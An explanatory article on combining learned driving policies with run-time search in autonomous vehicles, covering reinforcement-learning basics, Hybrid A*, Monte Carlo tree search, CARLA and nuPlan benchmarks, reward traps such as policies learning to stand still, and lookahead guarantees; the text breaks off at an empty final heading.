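# Combining learned driving policies with run-time search in autonomous vehicles

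## What is a learned driving policy, and what does search add to it?

An autonomous vehicle must turn sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking many times a second. The planner is the software that picks the car's next movement, and engineers build planners in two broad ways. One is to train a *driving policy*, a function (today usually a neural network) that maps the current traffic situation to the next action. The other is *run-time search*, also called test-time or decision-time search, in which the computer compares several possible action sequences while the car is driving and then acts. A learned policy is quick but can get stuck, for example by shuffling back and forth in front of a parking bay without getting in. Search can find a way out, but it takes computing time that a moving car may not have. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have therefore combined the two.

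### A parking manoeuvre in numbers

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a numerical reward instead of a teacher. A car reversing into a narrow bay is a simple example for introducing its terms. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios* (Tao, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026), from Bosch Research, sets up the problem as follows.

The *state* is the information on which the planner decides: the position of the rear axle, the heading, the angle of the front wheels, the outlines of nearby obstacles and the target pose (a position plus a heading). An *action* has two parts. The car moves a short fixed distance forward, the same distance back, or not at all, and the front wheels turn a notch left, a notch right, or stay as they are. A simplified car with one front and one rear wheel, the kinematic bicycle model, then gives the next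 state. For a move of length Δs (negative in reverse), heading θ, wheel angle δ and wheelbase W:

x′ = x + Δs·cos θ,  y′ = y + Δs·sin θ,  θ′ = θ + (Δs / W)·tan δ

The *reward* is a number that the simulator returns after each action. Tao and colleagues give a positive reward for reaching the target pose and a negative one for hitting something or straying too far. They also give small penalties for standing idle, for switching between forward and reverse, and for every step.

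A planner that cared only about the next reward would never accept a costly step now in order to park later. What counts is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward the further off it lies:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

As an invented example, suppose each step has a reward of −1, arrival adds 100, and γ is 0.9. If the car can reverse into the bay in three steps, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 99, or 78.3. If it pulls forward first and the policy then needs four more steps, the return is 61.5. These returns are the *Q-values* of the two actions. An action's Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The *state value* is the total future reward expected from the situation itself, before the next action is chosen. It is the average of the Q-values, weighted by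 how often the policy picks each action. If this policy reverses four times out of five and pulls forward otherwise, the state value is 0.8 × 78.3 + 0.2 × 61.5, or 74.9.

Both quantities depend on the policy that drives afterwards. If a policy always fails at the second half of a three-point turn, the first half has a low Q-value, no matter how good the complete turn would be.

### Learning from trial, and learning from human drivers

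Training starts with a policy that acts nearly at random in a simulator. The simulator repeats the task many times, and each attempt, or *episode*, ends in success, failure or a timeout. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q-values. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next state. The car then takes the action with the highest estimate.

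Actor-critic methods train two functions together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates state values. After each step the algorithm computes an *advantage*, r + γV(next state) − V(state), which measures how much better the step turned out than the critic's estimate. In the parking example the advantage of reversing is about +3.4 and that of pulling forward about −13.4, so training makes reversing more likely in that spot. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common method in the recent driving work, clips the ratio between the new and old probability of an action, typically at 10 or 20% either side of 1. This removes the incentive to change the policy drastically based on a single batch of experience. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers and found that more than 80% used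 model-free methods like these, which learn from experience without building a predictive model of the traffic.

Most systems that drive from camera images instead learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. Imitation is stable in training and scales well, but *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi EV, describes its limits. A recording contains only what actually happened, even where several actions would have been fine. Dangerous deviations and recoveries from them are rare in recordings. Recordings also lack the situations that the policy's own small errors lead to, so the errors compound once the car has drifted away from what humans did. A policy that learns by reinforcement experiences the results of its own mistakes and can learn to correct them, but it needs a vast amount of simulated driving. The Xiaomi team ran up to 196,608 simulated worlds in parallel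 on 96 graphics processors.

### Hybrid A*: searching for a path

Search can plan a way into the same bay without any training. *Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues, 2008) describes a standard method, Hybrid A*. It ran on Junior, Stanford's robot car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest for driverless vehicles. Hybrid A* adapts A*, a shortest-path algorithm from 1968. On a map grid, ordinary A* moves from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next, which no car can do. Hybrid A* also divides the car park into cells, by position and heading, but it stores in each cell the exact pose the car would reach there, so every path it returns is drivable.

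1. Put the starting pose on the *open list*, which holds poses that the search has reached but not yet explored. Each pose has a score f = g + h. Here g is the cost of the drive so far, and h, the *heuristic*, is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal.
2. Take the pose with the lowest f off the open list and enter its cell on the *closed list*, so that the search does not explore it again.
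3. From that pose, simulate a short drive at each of a few steering angles, forwards and in reverse. Discard any drive that hits an obstacle or ends in a closed cell.
4. Score the remaining new poses and add them to the open list. Where two fall in the same cell, keep the cheaper.
5. Every so often, compute the shortest curve from the current pose to the goal as if the car park were empty (a Reeds-Shepp curve). If that curve happens to hit nothing, the search is over.
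6. Otherwise go back to step 2, until a path reaches the goal or the open list runs out.

A pose that took 6 metres to reach and is an estimated 4 metres from the goal scores 10, so the search explores it before one that took 3 metres and has an estimated 9 to go. Real cost functions include things other than distance. The implementation in *DiffSlack* (2026) sets a penalty of 5 for reversing and 100 for switching direction, so its paths have few gear changes. Its cells are half a metre wide and cover 15° of heading. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) uses 5° steps, which separate poses more finely but give the search three times as many headings to explore.

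The heuristic h largely determines how long the search takes. In a simple scene, Dolgov and colleagues' search explored 21,515 poses when h was the straight-line distance to the goal, and 1,465 when h took the car's turning circle into account. The second heuristic ignores obstacles, so in a more complicated scene it led the search into dead ends, and the search explored 68,730 poses. Adding an estimate that measures the shortest way around obstacles but ignores the turning circle reduced this to 10,588. Both of these estimates are designed by hand, but a planner can also learn its heuristic from past drives. With any heuristic, Hybrid A* does not guarantee the best route, because it keeps only one pose per cell and may discard the one that would have led to the best path.

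### Monte Carlo tree search: averaging over futures

Hybrid A* suits a car park in which nothing else moves. Suppose now that another car is coming down the aisle and may or may not stop. The same action can then turn out well or badly, and the planner needs averages. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) obtains them by growing a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time. Each simulation has four steps:

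1. *Selection.* Start from the present situation and move down the tree, taking at each level the action with the highest score. In the standard form, which Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making*, give as their starting point, the score is Q(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Q(s,a) is the average result of action a so far, N(s) counts the visits to the situation, N(s,a) counts the tries of the action, and c sets how much the search explores.
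2. *Expansion.* At the edge of the tree, simulate an untried action and add the resulting situation as a new branch.
3. *Evaluation.* Estimate how the drive will go from there. The classic way is a *rollout*, a simulated continuation under a fixed and often crude policy. Newer planners take the state value from a trained network.
4. *Backup.* Carry the result back up the path just taken and update the averages and counts along it.

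When time runs out, the car takes the action with the most visits, and the process starts again at the next step. The square root in the score keeps the search from settling on an action too early. Suppose that after 100 simulations "wait for the other car" has 90 tries and an average of 0.7, while "reverse now" has 10 tries and an average of 0.5. With c = 1 the scores are 0.93 and 1.18, so the next simulation tries reversing, which has had too few tries to rule out. Many driving planners also use a *prior*, the probabilities that a learned policy gives to the actions, so that the search tries the likely ones first.

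### Fast and fixed, flexible and slow

A learned policy needs one pass through a neural network per step, whether the parking bay is easy or awkward. The heavy computation is all done in training. The network's weights stay fixed on the road, so the policy may choose a wrong action in a bay unlike any from training. If it always takes its highest-scoring action, it will repeat the mistake whenever the car returns to the same pose.

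Search plans a path for the specific parking bay in front of the car, but it has many alternatives to consider. With five steering angles in two directions, each segment has ten branches, so six segments in a row make a million sequences before the closed list and the heuristic prune any. Hoel and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can precompute a policy valid for every real traffic scene, while a planner that computes its answer on the road is more versatile but loses quality when computing time is short.

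Tao and colleagues compared a trained policy with Hybrid A* on 51 tight layouts, all rear-in parking. The policy succeeded in 92.2% of cases and took 0.20 seconds, while Hybrid A* succeeded in 47.1% and took 0.42 seconds. The direction of that result is believable, but I would not rely on the size of the time gap. The search came from a public code library, and Junior's planner, on a PC of its day, typically needed only 50 to 300 milliseconds for a full cycle that included smoothing the path.

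Unlike a policy on the road, search needs a model that predicts the result of each action. For parking among stationary obstacles, the three bicycle equations above are enough. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aradi, 2020) gives their limit as a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 g on a dry road. A more accurate dynamic model with three degrees of freedom takes 10 to 50 times as long to compute, and one with nine degrees of freedom and realistic tyres takes 100 to 300 times as long. A search repeats that computation on every branch. In traffic the model must also predict other drivers. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. If the prediction is wrong, the search will choose the best action for a situation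 that never arises.

The approach of combining a learned policy with search came from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat an 18-time world champion using Monte Carlo tree search combined with trained neural networks. Hoel and colleagues based their driving planner on its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which uses a neural network to guide the search and trains that network on the search results.

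### CARLA and nuPlan

Researchers test most of these planners in simulation, mostly in two simulators. One is CARLA, an open-source 3D world of towns and highways with configurable traffic, weather and sensors. Its main measure, the driving score, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists these factors as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for ignoring a stop sign. A car that completes 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

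Because penalties multiply, driving further on a long route can lower the score, as *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out. A car that runs one red light in every quarter of the route scores 25.7 after three quarters and 24.0 at the finish. Under these rules, no entry in version 2.0 of CARLA's public leaderboard scored above 6.8 out of 100. Version 2.1 changed the penalty to encourage finishing the route, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Bench2Drive, a CARLA test made up of separate scenarios, also reports a success rate, the share of scenarios that the car solves.

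nuPlan works from recordings instead: 1,300 hours of real city driving in 75 types of scenario, by the count in *CarPLAN* (2026). Its designers, in *NuPlan* (2021), defined three tasks. In the open-loop task the planner only has to match what the human driver did, and its output never moves the car. The other two are closed-loop tests, in which the planner's own actions change what it meets next. With non-reactive traffic the other road users follow their recorded tracks regardless, and may drive straight into a car that has stopped where the human did not. With reactive traffic they respond, usually under IDM. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100. *CaRL* (2025) describes it as a weighted average of progress, time to collision, respect for the speed limit and comfort, which drops to zero after a serious violation such as a collision. The usual test set, Val14, has 1,118 simulations.

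*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that scores in nuPlan's public challenge, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.15 between the open-loop and closed-loop tasks. This supports the complaint about imitation, since most entrants copied a human driver well but did worse once their own actions affected what happened next. The paper also notes that the metrics reward conservative driving, and that a planner that avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that drives more like a person. In the *CaRL* comparison, PDM-Closed, a planner built on hand-written rules, scores over 92 with both kinds of traffic, while the best learned policy scores 91.3 and 90.6.

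## Why do learned driving policies get stuck, and how far can training prevent it?

Papers on learned driving use "local optimum" or "local minimum" for two different failures, and a fix for one may not help with the other. A *training optimum* is a poor policy that training cannot leave, because every small change to the network makes the reward worse. A car that stands still on every road probably has this problem, and restarting training from different random weights may fix it. A *dead end* is a situation on the road in which the finished policy's preferred actions never reach the goal, although a route exists. A car that otherwise drives well but shuffles back and forth in front of one parking bay has met a dead end. It may need only a nudge into a slightly different pose, or a planner that tries other actions.

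Policies can get stuck in local optima because of the way training improves them. PPO, for example, tries slight variations on its current behaviour and shifts the network towards those that earned more reward. Most deep reinforcement learning methods search locally like this and so risk getting trapped, as *Improving the Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Domains using Planning* (2020) points out. *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making* (2015) defines a local optimum in practical terms as a region of possible policies in which the policy is "unlikely to improve via noisy local search". Under this definition, a better policy may exist, even a fairly similar one, but training's random variations will rarely find it.

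### Roach: learning to stand still

The clearest driving example is a few years old. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, used PPO to train a policy called Roach in the CARLA simulator. The policy receives a bird's-eye image of the road, the route, the traffic and the lights, drawn from the simulator's own data, and sets the steering and acceleration ten times a second. At each step the reward is a sum of several terms:

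- For speed, 1 − |s − s_desired| / 6, where s is the car's speed in metres per second. The desired speed is 6 on a free road and falls to 0 as the car nears an obstacle or a red light.
- For position, −0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre line of its route.
- For heading, −1 for each radian by which the car points away from the route.
- For steering, −0.1 whenever the steering angle changes noticeably.
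- At the end of an episode, −1 − s for a collision, a red light or a stop sign, and −1 for straying more than 3.5 metres from the route or for being blocked, which means moving slower than 0.1 metres per second for over 90 seconds.

A car that stands still on a free road, in the middle of its lane, receives a reward of 0 per step. A policy early in training might drive at 3 metres per second, one metre off the centre line, with a heading error of 0.2 radians and jerky steering. It would receive 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3 per step, and soon a final penalty as well. The penalty for being blocked hardly matters, because it comes after 900 steps. With Zhang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of −1 that far off counts for about −0.0001. They found that plain PPO got stuck standing still.

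Plain PPO already included the usual encouragement to explore, an *entropy* bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability evenly over all actions. Zhang and colleagues added a more specific one, the exploration loss:

L_exp = λ · KL(π ‖ p_z), for the last 100 steps of an episode only

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities π are from a chosen distribution p_z. The label z is the event that ended the episode, and each event has its own p_z. If the car was blocked, p_z favours the throttle, with an average of 0.71 on a scale from full braking (0) to full throttle (1). After a collision or a run red light, it favours the brake, with an average of 0.29. After the car has left its route, p_z spreads the steering evenly over all angles. The loss pushes the policy to try these alternatives only in the ten seconds before the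 event.

With this loss, PPO learned to drive, though slowly and with large differences between runs. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over actions with a Beta distribution, which stays within the range that the pedals and steering allow, and this helped substantially. Some training runs with the Beta distribution alone still collapsed for lack of exploration, and only the combination was stable. The exploration loss made training more reliable but did not produce a better driver. The best policies trained with and without it both completed 72% of the 76 test routes.

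### Why waiting at a green light can pay

*CaRL*, from the University of Tübingen, describes a less obvious problem with the same reward. The team retrained Roach on version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard, where the traffic is faster and the situations are more dangerous. After about 2 million simulated steps, the car would stop at a traffic light and stay there when the light turned green. A car stopped at a red light is at exactly the desired speed, so it receives the full speed reward of 1 at every step. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green for a short time, so a car that waits through the green soon receives the full reward again.

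A small sum shows when this pays. Suppose that the light has just turned green and will stay green for 5 seconds (50 steps), then red for 25 seconds (250 steps). These timings are invented, while the reward and the discount factor of 0.99 are Roach's. The waiting car collects nothing for 50 steps and then 1 per step for 250 steps:

0.99⁵⁰ × (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.605 × 91.9 ≈ 55.6

Later red phases raise the total to about 58. A perfect driver on a free road would collect 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. Suppose a policy early in training instead collects 0.8 per step and has a 1% chance per step of crashing at 5 metres per second, which loses it 6 points and ends the episode. The value V of driving then satisfies V = 0.8 − 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so V is about 37.

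For this beginner, waiting is worth 58 and driving 37. With these numbers, driving becomes the better choice only once the policy crashes less than about once every 30 seconds. Until then, setting off from the light a little more often earns the policy less, so PPO pushes it back towards waiting. The policy therefore gets little of the practice at the far side of the junction that would make driving worthwhile.

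Many of the Tübingen training runs eventually escaped the habit, but traces of it remained. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and sped up again once past it, presumably because slowing down raises the chance of catching the next red.

### Larger mini-batches and a simpler reward

PPO adjusts the network in many small updates, each based on a *mini-batch* of recorded steps. The average over the mini-batch gives the gradient, an estimate of the direction in which to change the weights. Large mini-batches are attractive because they let many simulators collect driving in parallel. The Tübingen team compared two sizes, using Roach's reward and a simpler one of their own. The results are driving scores on longest6 v2, which has 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 kilometres with staged dangerous situations. Each score is an average over five training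 runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Reward in *CaRL* | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Under Roach's reward, the larger mini-batch lowered the score from 34 to 2. This time the policy fell into the same trap that Zhang and colleagues had encountered. On many routes the car stood still, which gave it good position and heading rewards but a poor speed reward. By the end of training it had started to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

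The team hypothesizes that larger mini-batches smooth the gradient. A small mini-batch gives a noisy estimate, and the noise occasionally knocks the policy out of a shallow trap. Averaging over four times as many steps removes much of that noise. This is plausible, but the experiment also changed the number of updates. It enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, so the same total amount of driving allowed only a quarter as many updates. A policy that was just beginning to accelerate when training stopped may have been learning slowly as well as trapped. Fewer updates cannot explain everything, though, because the policy with the simpler reward improved from 21 to 38 under the same change.

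The simpler reward is:

r_t = RC_t × ∏ p_t − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route the car completed during step t. Each p_t is a factor between 0 and 1 for a rule, such as the speed limit, that the car should normally keep but may break in an emergency. The factor is 1 while the car keeps the rule and lower otherwise. Serious infractions end the episode, so the car gets no further reward. T is an additional final penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

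Each training route offers 100 points over about 1 kilometre, so each metre earns about 0.1. Leaving the discount aside, a beginner policy that crashes after 50 metres earns 5 points and loses 1 for the crash, while one that waits at a green light earns 0. Driving therefore beats standing still if the car covers more than about 10 metres before crashing. The team kept the crash penalty, T, small so that it would not discourage the policy from setting off. The 100-point limit also means that no behaviour can earn rewards indefinitely, as waiting for red lights does.

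The reward also has the same best policy as the driving score, which is to complete the route without an infraction. By contrast, *CaRL* describes an earlier reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road but gave nothing for progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, standing still is the best possible policy under that reward, so no amount of exploration would help.

The drawback of the simple reward is that it gives the policy little guidance. Roach's reward depends at every step on how closely the car matches a target speed and position on the road, while route completion only rewards forward progress. This probably explains the drop from 34 to 21 at the smaller mini-batch size. Earlier researchers had concluded that simple rewards do not work in traffic. The Tübingen team suspects that PPO can learn from this one because it uses long sums of actual rewards, and that methods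 based on Q-learning might have more trouble with it, but they did not test this.

They then raised the amount of training from 10 million to 300 million samples and the mini-batch size from 1,024 to 16,384. Each sample is a tenth of a second of driving, so 300 million samples is a little under a year of continuous driving. Training took a week on one server with eight graphics processors. The driving score rose from 31 to 64, and the spread between runs fell from 7 to 2.

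The starting score of 31 is lower than the 38 in the table because the team had since extended the policy's view of the road ahead from 30 to 78 metres and stopped showing it the planned route between junctions. The policy then hit fewer vehicles but took more wrong turns, and its score at 10 million samples fell by 10 points. Some of the gain from scale therefore recovers that loss. Sample count and mini-batch size also rose together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Even so, 300 million samples is 30 times as many as earlier work on CARLA had used, and Roach's reward had already failed at a much smaller mini-batch.

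On the same routes, Roach with its original settings scored 22. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver, scored 73, and PlanT, which imitates it, scored 62. PDM-Lite has an unfair advantage because it knows which dangerous situation is coming. All of these planners also receive perfect information about the surrounding traffic, which a real car does not have.

The problem returned when the team went back to adding reward terms together. For the nuPlan benchmark, they used a reward that adds up progress, speed, comfort and time to collision, weighted as in the benchmark, and this raised their nuPlan score a little. In preliminary experiments on CARLA, the same reward made the policy worse, because a stationary car gets the maximum score on every term except progress. nuPlan training avoids this partly by accident, because each simulation starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed,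 and replayed traffic may run into a car that stops.

### Other ways out of a training optimum

Changing the reward removes a trap, but another approach is to keep the reward and explore more widely. PPO is an *on-policy* method, so it learns only from driving that the current policy has just produced. If that policy stands still, PPO has only examples of standing still to learn from. An *off-policy* method also learns from stored older driving, including the random attempts from the start of training.

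Hart, Rychly and Knoll (2020), in *Lane-Merging Using Policy-based Reinforcement Learning and Post-Optimization*, state that on-policy methods are more likely to get stuck in local minima, so they chose an off-policy method, Soft Actor-Critic, but did not compare the two. Liang (2018), in *CIRL*, had reported that another off-policy method, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, often fell into local optima after too many failed explorations, and therefore started the exploration from demonstrations by human drivers. Off-policy methods can learn from a memory of old attempts, but this is of little use if almost all of them are crashes, so what the memory contains probably matters more than whether the method has one.

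A planner can also supply the good examples. *Improving the Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Domains using Planning* proposes letting a kinodynamic planner, which respects the machine's physical limits on motion, explore in simulation, then training the policy on the data it records. *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making* reviews guided policy search, in which a separate guide policy produces sample drives. Training limits how much the guide and the learner can differ, so that the guide gradually moves the learner out of a bad region. Both methods use the planner or guide only during training, and the finished policy drives without it.

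Agarwal (2020), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Learning to Drive in Urban Settings*, combined search and training in yet another way. Agarwal had trained a PPO driving policy in CARLA six times. The average reward was close to its maximum after 4.5 million steps and fell drastically after 5.5 million. Three runs collapsed, two stayed stable, and one never explored enough to get good. Agarwal's answer, Exploratory Policy Search, works as follows:

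1. Make K copies of the current network.
2. Train each copy separately for the same number of steps. Random differences in what they try send the copies in different directions.
3. Let each copy drive, and measure its average reward.
4. Keep the best copy, discard the others and return to step 1.

Despite its name, the method compares training runs rather than driving actions, so it affects which policy training reaches but does nothing at run time. On four simulated robot-movement tasks it did better on average than plain PPO, and it still did better on three of them when PPO got the same amount of computation. On the CARLA driving task it gave no significant benefit. Five copies used five times the computation of plain PPO and did marginally better, while three copies did worse. Agarwal conjectured that the method does not protect against the collapse itself. Selecting the best copy can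 help only when at least one avoids the collapse, so it fails if the reward leads every copy to collapse.

### Why a good policy still has dead ends

A policy that has escaped every local optimum during training can still fail in particular places, for two main reasons. First, training maximises the *average* return over all the situations that the simulator generates. Suppose 98% of episodes are ordinary and 2% involve an awkward junction. A change to the network that raises the return by 1 in ordinary episodes and lowers it by 40 at the junction changes the average by 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 40, or +0.18. Training therefore favours the change, although the car may now never get through the junction. The network uses the same weights for every situation, so if its size is limited, training makes many such trade-offs. Second, the simulator never generates some situations. Hart and colleagues note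 that training cannot explore every configuration of traffic, and that the network may fail to generalise to the ones it missed.

The other reason is that small errors in the Q-values can make the car repeat the same moves in a loop. Suppose the car can be in pose X or pose Y, which are one move apart, and can get into the bay in 20 steps from either. With the parking reward from the previous section (−1 per step, with 100 added on arrival) and a discount factor of 0.99, the correct Q-value of starting the manoeuvre is 64.4 in both poses. Moving to the other pose first takes 21 steps in total, so its correct Q-value is 62.8.

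Now suppose the network underestimates the manoeuvre's value by 3%, at 62.5 in both poses. At X, moving to Y then has the highest estimate, and at Y, moving back to X does. The car shuffles between the two forever, and its actual return is −100, the discounted sum of −1 per step.

Further training would correct this error if it visited the two poses. Q-learning would lower the value of moving to Y toward −1 plus 0.99 times the best estimate at Y, which is 61.2. Starting the manoeuvre would then have the higher value. The dead ends that remain are therefore likely to be in poses that training rarely visited. Q-learning does not make these corrections on the road.

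Randomness would also break the loop. During training, a PPO policy samples its actions from a distribution, so it eventually does something else. Developers usually turn sampling off for testing. Roach normally takes the most probable action, and the CaRL policy takes the average one. This makes the driving smoother but removes the chance of leaving a loop by luck.

Published results rarely count dead ends directly, but a few figures suggest how often they occur. Agarwal's policy received exact measurements of the traffic around it and drove on a CARLA benchmark with dense traffic. In the town where it had trained, it succeeded in 95.4% of episodes and timed out in 2.8%. In a new town, it succeeded in 91.2% and timed out in 3.2%, so more than a third of its failures there were timeouts, in which the car hit nothing but did not arrive. With no traffic, the policy never failed.

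The trained Roach policy got blocked between 0.09 and 0.14 times per kilometre on the 2021 leaderboard routes, or about once every 7 to 11 kilometres. CARLA's hand-written Autopilot got blocked more often, between 0.16 and 0.22 times per kilometre, and about twice as often as Roach in the benchmark's test towns. Some of Roach's stalls were probably traffic jams that no planner could have left, so its figures are best read as upper limits on how often the policy itself caused the blockage.

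Other results cannot show whether a policy gets stuck. Hart and colleagues' lane-merging policy had a success rate of 97.3% in tests of merging among four vehicles and 96.1% in tests of highway merging. They counted any run that reached the end of the simulation without a collision as a success, so a car that stayed in its own lane and never merged would also have counted.

### Self-play at scale

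If policies get stuck in situations that training rarely covers, one response is to train on so much driving that few such situations remain. *Self-play* does this by having copies of the same policy drive all the cars in the simulation. *TerraZero* (2026) explains why training then gets harder gradually without anyone designing a curriculum. The other cars start out as unskilled as the policy and improve along with it.

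For the largest demonstration, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow. It simulates 42 years of driving per hour on a single computer with eight graphics processors. The policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers, and set new records on three driving benchmarks. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

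Gigaflow also deals with the training optimum, but differently from CaRL. Its simulator randomly varies the weights of the reward terms from car to car. The policy receives the weights as an input, so it learns a range of driving styles, and the engineers choose one after training. A combination of weights that would trap a policy trained on it alone is then only one among many. *CaRL* points out that this takes more samples. Gigaflow needed a trillion, while a version of the CaRL policy reached a similar score on nuPlan with a billion. The counts are not quite comparable, since Gigaflow counts every car in the simulation as a separate sample. Gigaflow's simulator is also so fast that the total computing was about the same.

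The evidence on dead ends is indirect. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives Gigaflow's record as more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but it defines an incident as a collision or a departure from the road, so a stationary car blocking a junction does not count. Training on billions of kilometres of varied traffic should reduce the number of situations in which the policy stalls, but the incident count does not measure this. The same paper describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with open software, as a step towards driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

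A policy trained by self-play can also learn habits that work only among copies of itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe such conventions as effective but alien, and incompatible with people. If all the copies have learned, for example, that the car on the narrower road goes first, the policy may pull out in front of a human driver who doesn't know the rule. Further training against copies does not fix this, because any copy that departs from the convention alone does worse. The whole group is therefore stuck at a training optimum, even though each car drives well by the simulator's measure.

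To keep self-play close to human behaviour, *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would predict. This keeps the policy recognisable to other road users, but *TerraZero* notes that it requires a separate reference model alongside the policy. Gigaflow also has limited variety. According to *TerraZero*, all its maps are synthetic and all its vehicles handle the same way. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) introduces a simulator that gives the policy images instead of lists of objects and is fast enough for self-play. This brings the method closer to a car with cameras, but a policy that reads images can still get stuck.

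### Training a second policy as a fallback

One training method aims directly at the moment when the preferred plan stops working. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning produces one policy, the one with the best expected result. If a sensor degrades or another driver does something unplanned, that policy may fail, and the training has kept no alternative. They therefore train further policies in the same simulator and subtract a penalty from their reward:

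penalty = α / (distance + δ)

The distance measures how far the new policy's path through the situation is from an earlier policy's usual path. The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps it finite when the paths coincide. A policy that copies an earlier one receives the full penalty, α / δ, so it has to find another solution.

In Lecerf and colleagues' test, the car turns left across oncoming traffic. It can speed up and pass in front of the other vehicles, or slow down and pass between them. Ordinary training settles on whichever is better on average. With the penalty, a second policy can learn the other option, and they report that the method found useful policies that ordinary training would have missed.

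This gives the car alternatives to try in a dead end, but only from a short list made in advance. The developer has to decide how many fallbacks to train based on which changes seem likely, and the computation needed for the penalties grows with the square of that number. A higher-level controller has to detect that the first policy is failing and switch. Each fallback is also a fixed policy and may have its own dead ends. Lecerf and colleagues designed the method for cases where no model of the traffic is available. They write that alternatives are much easier to find with a model, because a planner can explore the new conditions before the car acts.

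## When can search find a way out that the policy misses?

A planner with a model of the car's surroundings can simulate a manoeuvre before the car attempts it. If the model is exact and the policy's value estimates are correct, this provably never makes the car drive worse than its policy would. However, those estimates are least likely to be correct at a dead end.

### Why lookahead cannot do worse than the policy

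Suppose that the planner knows the true state values V of its policy. At each step it simulates every action once, adds the reward r to γ times the value of the resulting situation, and takes the action with the highest total. This is *one-step lookahead*. The state value is an average of the Q-values, and the highest of several numbers is never below their average. The planner's choice at the first situation s₀ therefore satisfies V(s₀) ≤ r₀ + γV(s₁). The same holds at s₁, and so on along the drive:

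V(s₀) ≤ r₀ + γV(s₁) ≤ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) ≤ …

The last term shrinks towards zero, leaving the return of the car that plans at every step. That return is at least V(s₀), the policy's own. In the parking example from the first section, the policy's state value was 74.9. A planner with one-step lookahead always reverses there and so gets at least 78.3. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the improved policy performs at least as well as the original from any starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the improvement is strict unless the original policy was already optimal.

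However, the move that improves on the policy may not be available from the pose where the car is stuck. Suppose the car from the last section, which shuffles between poses X and Y, can get out by moving through pose Z₁ to pose Z₂. The policy can finish the manoeuvre from Z₂, but from Z₁ it steers back to X. The true value of the policy is then −100 at X, Y and Z₁, so one-step lookahead from X cannot distinguish between them. Two-step lookahead reaches Z₂, where the value is positive, and the car gets out. In general, if the car can reach a pose within H moves from which the policy can finish on its own, a planner that searches H moves deep using the policy's true values will get the car to the goal.

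*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) gives a similar guarantee that, in problems without a discount, the planner will reach its goal if the original policy has a finite cost from every starting point. A policy with a dead end fails this condition because its cost there is infinite. With a discount, the cost stays finite, as with the −100 above, so the comparison still works.

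Lookahead can also escape some of the local optima where a policy gets stuck in training. Under the reward with which Roach learned to stand still, a planner that compares the actions one by one would immediately find that accelerating in a straight line earns more than not moving.

### What a wrong value estimate can cost

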